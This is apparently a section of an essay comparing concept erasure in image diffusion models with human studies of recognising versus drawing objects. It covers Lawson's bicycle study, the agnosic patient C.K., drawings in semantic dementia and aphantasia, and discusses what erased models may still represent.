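The comparison with patients is useful mainly because it shows how tests differ in difficulty. Telling a church from a tench is a forced choice, while drawing a church from a prompt is more like naming a face without a list of names. A model can therefore pass the first test and fail the second because the second is harder, as a damaged face-recognition network can.

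The dispute about awareness has no counterpart in these tests, because an erased model that draws a living room when prompted for a church gives no report of what it knows to compare with its performance. The results still depend on a criterion, but a person or a classifier applies it when judging whether the picture counts as a church, whereas blindsight patients decide for themselves how strong a signal is enough for a "yes".

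Experimenters also know much more about a model's damage than about a patient's, because they usually have a copy of the model from before the erasure. Nobody has an earlier copy of GY's brain, which had decades to reorganise after his accident. Scans show that its connections differ from other people's.

The damage is also in a different place. D.B. and GY lost the main route by which visual signals reach the cortex, and they could still respond because other routes from the eye survived. A model with a concept erased still receives photographs as well as before, but its path from a word to a picture has failed. The routes that bypass the visual cortex in people are therefore no reason to expect a similar bypass in an image model.

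## People who recognise what they cannot draw

People with healthy brains also fail to draw things they recognise at a glance. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, gave 81 psychology students, prospective students and parents a sketch of a bicycle without its pedals, its chain and part of its frame, and asked them to draw in what was missing. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle. A common one was a chain looped around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. For each part, the participants then chose which of four pictures showed it in its usual position. Lawson repeated the test with three other groups:

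| Group | At least one error in drawing | At least one error in choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% |
| 94 non-experts, told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% |
| 68 cycling enthusiasts | 9% | 13% |
| 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 16% | 12% |

Unfamiliarity with bicycles can't explain the errors. Even among participants who rarely or never cycled, 97% had learned to ride and 45% owned a bicycle. The hint given to the second group didn't help. That group had higher error rates, which Lawson attributes largely to its larger share of women, who made more errors than men throughout.

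People could draw something badly because they lack drawing skill, because they can't recall what it looks like, or because their representation of it never included the missing detail. People who only lack drawing skill should still be able to choose the right picture. People with poor recall should too, if seeing the right picture helps them remember, as category names helped Tulving and Pearlstone's students. But Lawson's participants chose almost as badly as they drew, and did well only when they could look at a real bicycle or knew bicycles well. This fits a representation that lacks the detail better than it fits poor drawing skill or poor recall.

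For the chain, the two tests agree even more closely than the raw figures suggest. In the first group, 36% drew it wrongly and 28% chose the wrong picture, but someone who picks one of four pictures at random is right a quarter of the time. If a fraction $u$ of people don't know where the chain goes and all of them guess, the error rate is

$$e=\tfrac{3}{4}\,u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{0.28}{0.75}\approx 0.37$$

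Some people probably believed something false about the chain instead of guessing, which would bring $u$ closer to 28%. Either way, the pictures revealed little knowledge that the drawings had not.

Nearly all the participants could presumably tell a bicycle from a car, so an easier recognition test would have given a very different impression of what they knew. One participant commented, "I know a bike when I see it". Lawson points out that few other things are shaped like a bicycle, so people can recognise one without storing much detail.

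Drawing from life requires much less recall than drawing from memory, but many adults find it hard too. In their review of drawing errors, Chamberlain and Wagemans emphasise the importance of accurately perceiving both the subject and one's own drawing.

### Learning to draw and learning to recognise

If drawing and recognition use the same representation, practice at drawing something should make it easier to recognise. Fan, Yamins and Turk-Browne (2018), in *Common Object Representations for Visual Production and Recognition*, first tested whether practice improved drawing. They had 593 people draw objects online while an image network trained on photographs classified each drawing. Each person drew sixteen objects, practised four similar ones five times each, then drew all sixteen again. The share of drawings that the network identified correctly rose by 5.2 percentage points for the practised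 objects. Drawings of the other twelve did not reliably improve, so people had not simply become better at drawing with a mouse.

They might, however, have learned only a sequence of strokes. To test this, Fan and colleagues gave 72 other people a recognition test before and after practice. Each person drew two objects, such as a sedan and a limousine, 16 times each. In the recognition test, they saw a blend of the two for one second and had to choose which it was. A curve describes how often someone answers "sedan":

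$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-x_0)}}$$

Here $x$ is how far the blend lies towards the sedan, $x_0$ is the value of $x$ at which the person gives each answer half the time, and $k$ is the steepness of the curve. A higher $k$ means the person sorts the blends more consistently. For example, with $x_0=0.5$ and $k=10$, the person answers "sedan" 73% of the time for a blend at 0.6. With $k=15$, this rises to 82%.

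After practice, $k$ rose for the pair that people had drawn but not for a control pair from the same category. Another 72 people watched the same drawings appear stroke by stroke, and their recognition didn't improve, so the benefit came from drawing the objects and not just from seeing them more often.

This is better evidence of a shared representation than a correlation between artistic skill and visual ability would be, because the experimenters assigned the objects each person drew. But Fan and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have changed how people chose between the two labels without changing how the objects looked to them. They also replaced 25 of the original 72 participants in the drawing group because the curve didn't fit their answers.

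Brain scans support the idea that recognition and drawing share representations. Fan, Wammes and colleagues (2020), in *Relating Visual Production and Recognition of Objects in Human Visual Cortex*, found that when people draw an object, their visual cortex shows the same activity patterns as when they see it, even after the picture has disappeared. Unified image models may share less between the two abilities. When Wang and colleagues taught such models new facts through one ability, the other often hardly changed.

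### A man who could not recognise his own drawings

A patient known as C.K. could draw objects but had trouble recognising them by sight. Behrmann, Winocur and Moscovitch tested him after a head injury in a road accident (*Dissociation between mental imagery and object recognition in a brain-damaged patient*, 1992). He named only 18 of 60 line drawings, while people of similar age and schooling average 57. He thought an asparagus was "a rose twig with thorns". Yet he had good eyesight, recognised faces easily, and could name objects by touch, so he hadn't lost their names or forgotten what they were.

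C.K. could still draw from memory. He drew 30 things he had failed to recognise, and every drawing except the seahorse was accurate. When the researchers later showed him his own drawings, he could not identify any of them. He also made no mistakes on questions that most people answer by picturing something, such as whether a kangaroo has a long tail for its size.

Behrmann and colleagues considered whether the brain keeps separate representations for imagining and perceiving objects, or one set that imagery and perception reach by different routes. They preferred the single set because it accounts more simply for both C.K. and patients with intact perception but impaired imagery.

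*Intact Visual Imagery and Impaired Visual Perception* (Behrmann, Moscovitch and Winocur, 1994), a longer study of C.K., traced his difficulty to grouping or separating the parts of what he saw. If so, the problem arose before he could compare the object with anything in memory. Kosslyn, a psychologist who studies imagery, explains that imagery uses stored information and can therefore work even when the brain fails to process visual input. As with modal aphasia in unified models, drawing was the better test of what C.K. had kept.

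*Impaired drawing from memory in a visual agnosic patient* (1992) describes a man with the opposite pattern. He could recognise certain objects but not draw them from memory. He copied drawings flawlessly, so poor drawing skill is an unlikely cause. The paper's explanation is that he couldn't access his stored knowledge of what objects look like. But his mental imagery was normal when tested, and imagery seems to need much of the same knowledge, so his case is harder to interpret than C.K.'s.

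### Ducks with four legs

Semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, affects drawings differently. In *A duck with four legs*, Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2003) asked six patients to draw 64 animals, fruits and artefacts from their names. The researchers listed the features that most healthy people drew for each item, such as a duck's beak and webbed feet. On average, the patients drew 53% of these features and healthy people drew 95%. The patients who drew worst were also worst at naming pictures and matching words to pictures, with correlations of at least 0.96, though from only six patients.

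In the mistaken drawings, man-made objects lost their distinctive features and became more like plain boxes. Animals also lost distinctive features, but sometimes gained features that are common in other animals, such as four legs on a duck.

Three more patients drew the same items while looking at a picture, from memory about ten seconds after seeing it, and from the name alone. They did best with the picture in view and worst with only the name. Bozeat and colleagues scored each feature by the proportion of items in its category that have it. If healthy people draw wings on six of eight birds, for example, wings score 0.75 for birds. The patients most often left out features that few similar items have, and most often wrongly added features that many have.

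Anyone can forget part of a picture in ten seconds, so the patients also copied meaningless shapes after the same delay. All three scored within the range of four healthy people, but on the hardest shapes they averaged 16.7 points against the healthy group's 22.0, so ordinary forgetting may have contributed to their errors. Forgetting wouldn't easily explain why most of the features they added came from similar things, though. *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* also reports a gradual loss of knowledge in the drawings of 19 patients.

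These errors suggest that if an image model's representation of a church were damaged, the churches it drew should lose their distinctive details first and look more like typical buildings. ESD-u often produced churches without crosses, which looks like this kind of damage, but the model might still represent crosses without drawing them.

The half-finished pictures that Lu and colleagues gave to altered models are somewhat like delayed copies. Their classifier recorded only whether the finished picture showed the concept. Counting the features that a model restored, omitted or wrongly added would show more of what it had retained. Half-finished pictures of unrelated things would check for general damage, as the meaningless shapes did for the patients.

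### Drawing without mental images

Bainbridge and colleagues reported in 2021 that people with aphantasia included fewer objects and less colour than other people when drawing photographed scenes from memory. But they placed the objects just as accurately, and added fewer things that hadn't been in the photographs. The two groups did equally well when copying the photographs, so a difference in drawing skill is unlikely to explain the result.

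Brain damage can also affect memory for objects and memory for layout separately. *Two visual systems in mental imagery* (1985) describes one patient who had trouble describing faces, animals and colours from memory, and another who had trouble describing where things were.

It is less clear whether the missing objects were lost from memory or only inaccessible. *Loss of imagery phenomenology with intact visuo-spatial task performance* describes a patient who no longer experienced mental images but still did well on tests of imagery and visual memory. A person can therefore retain visual information without experiencing mental images. A forced-choice memory test would also help distinguish lost memories from inaccessible ones.

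### Naming a figure only after drawing it

People sometimes recognise what they have imagined only after they draw it. Vallée-Tourangeau and Ross (2025), in *Externalizing Imagery*, had 29 students assemble figures in their heads from spoken instructions. For one figure, a candle, the students imagined a tall, thin rectangle, added a short line at the bottom, turned everything upside down, and put a teardrop on the line. They had 10 seconds to write down its name and 30 seconds to draw it, and could then try again to name it.

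Each student did this for three figures, making 87 attempts. The students named the figure before drawing it in 37 attempts. In the 50 attempts where the mental image alone wasn't enough, they named the figure after drawing it in 25 and never named it in the other 25. Chambers and Reisberg had found something similar in 1985 with a drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit. People who saw one animal couldn't find the other in their mental image of the drawing, but could find it after drawing the image on paper.

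In these cases the mental image contained enough information for a correct drawing, although the person couldn't yet name what it showed. But the students also had extra time and a second chance to answer. To show that drawing itself helped, another group would need to spend the same 30 seconds imagining the figure without drawing it. Drawing may also help because people no longer have to keep all the parts in mind. Some people can recognise such figures without drawing them, and Behrmann, Moscovitch and Winocur (1994) found that even C.K. could recognise objects newly assembled in his imagination.

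### How close the comparison is

Drawing an object from its name resembles rendering from a prompt more closely than blindsight does. A person asked to draw a bicycle, like an image model, starts with a word and has to supply the appearance from memory, while a patient with blindsight responds to something in front of them.

Unlike image models, people draw with their hands, and a clumsy hand can spoil a drawing of something they remember well. The nearest equivalent in Stable Diffusion is the decoder. The erasure methods discussed here leave it unchanged, and it still produces clear pictures of other things, so it is unlikely to be why the model can't draw a church.

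People can also look at a sketch, see that it is wrong and start again. Suppose that someone draws a bicycle correctly one time in five but always recognises a correct drawing. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct drawing in five is

$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%$$

A diffusion model's ordinary sampler doesn't check whether its output looks like a church, or start again if it doesn't, though Lu and colleagues used an outside classifier to make this kind of check. C.K. is the person most like an image model in this respect. He drew well but couldn't identify his own drawings, so he could hardly have corrected them by recognising what they showed.

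Lawson's explanation for bad drawings may not apply to image models either. People may never learn where a bicycle's chain goes because they can recognise a bicycle without knowing. A denoiser's training loss includes errors in every part of the picture, so training adjusts the weights to capture the chain too. The original model's pictures also show how much detail of a concept it could draw before the concept was erased. Lawson's participants probably never knew the details they got wrong. Their case is closer to that of cassette players in Stable Diffusion, which seldom drew them recognisably even before anyone tried to erase the concept.
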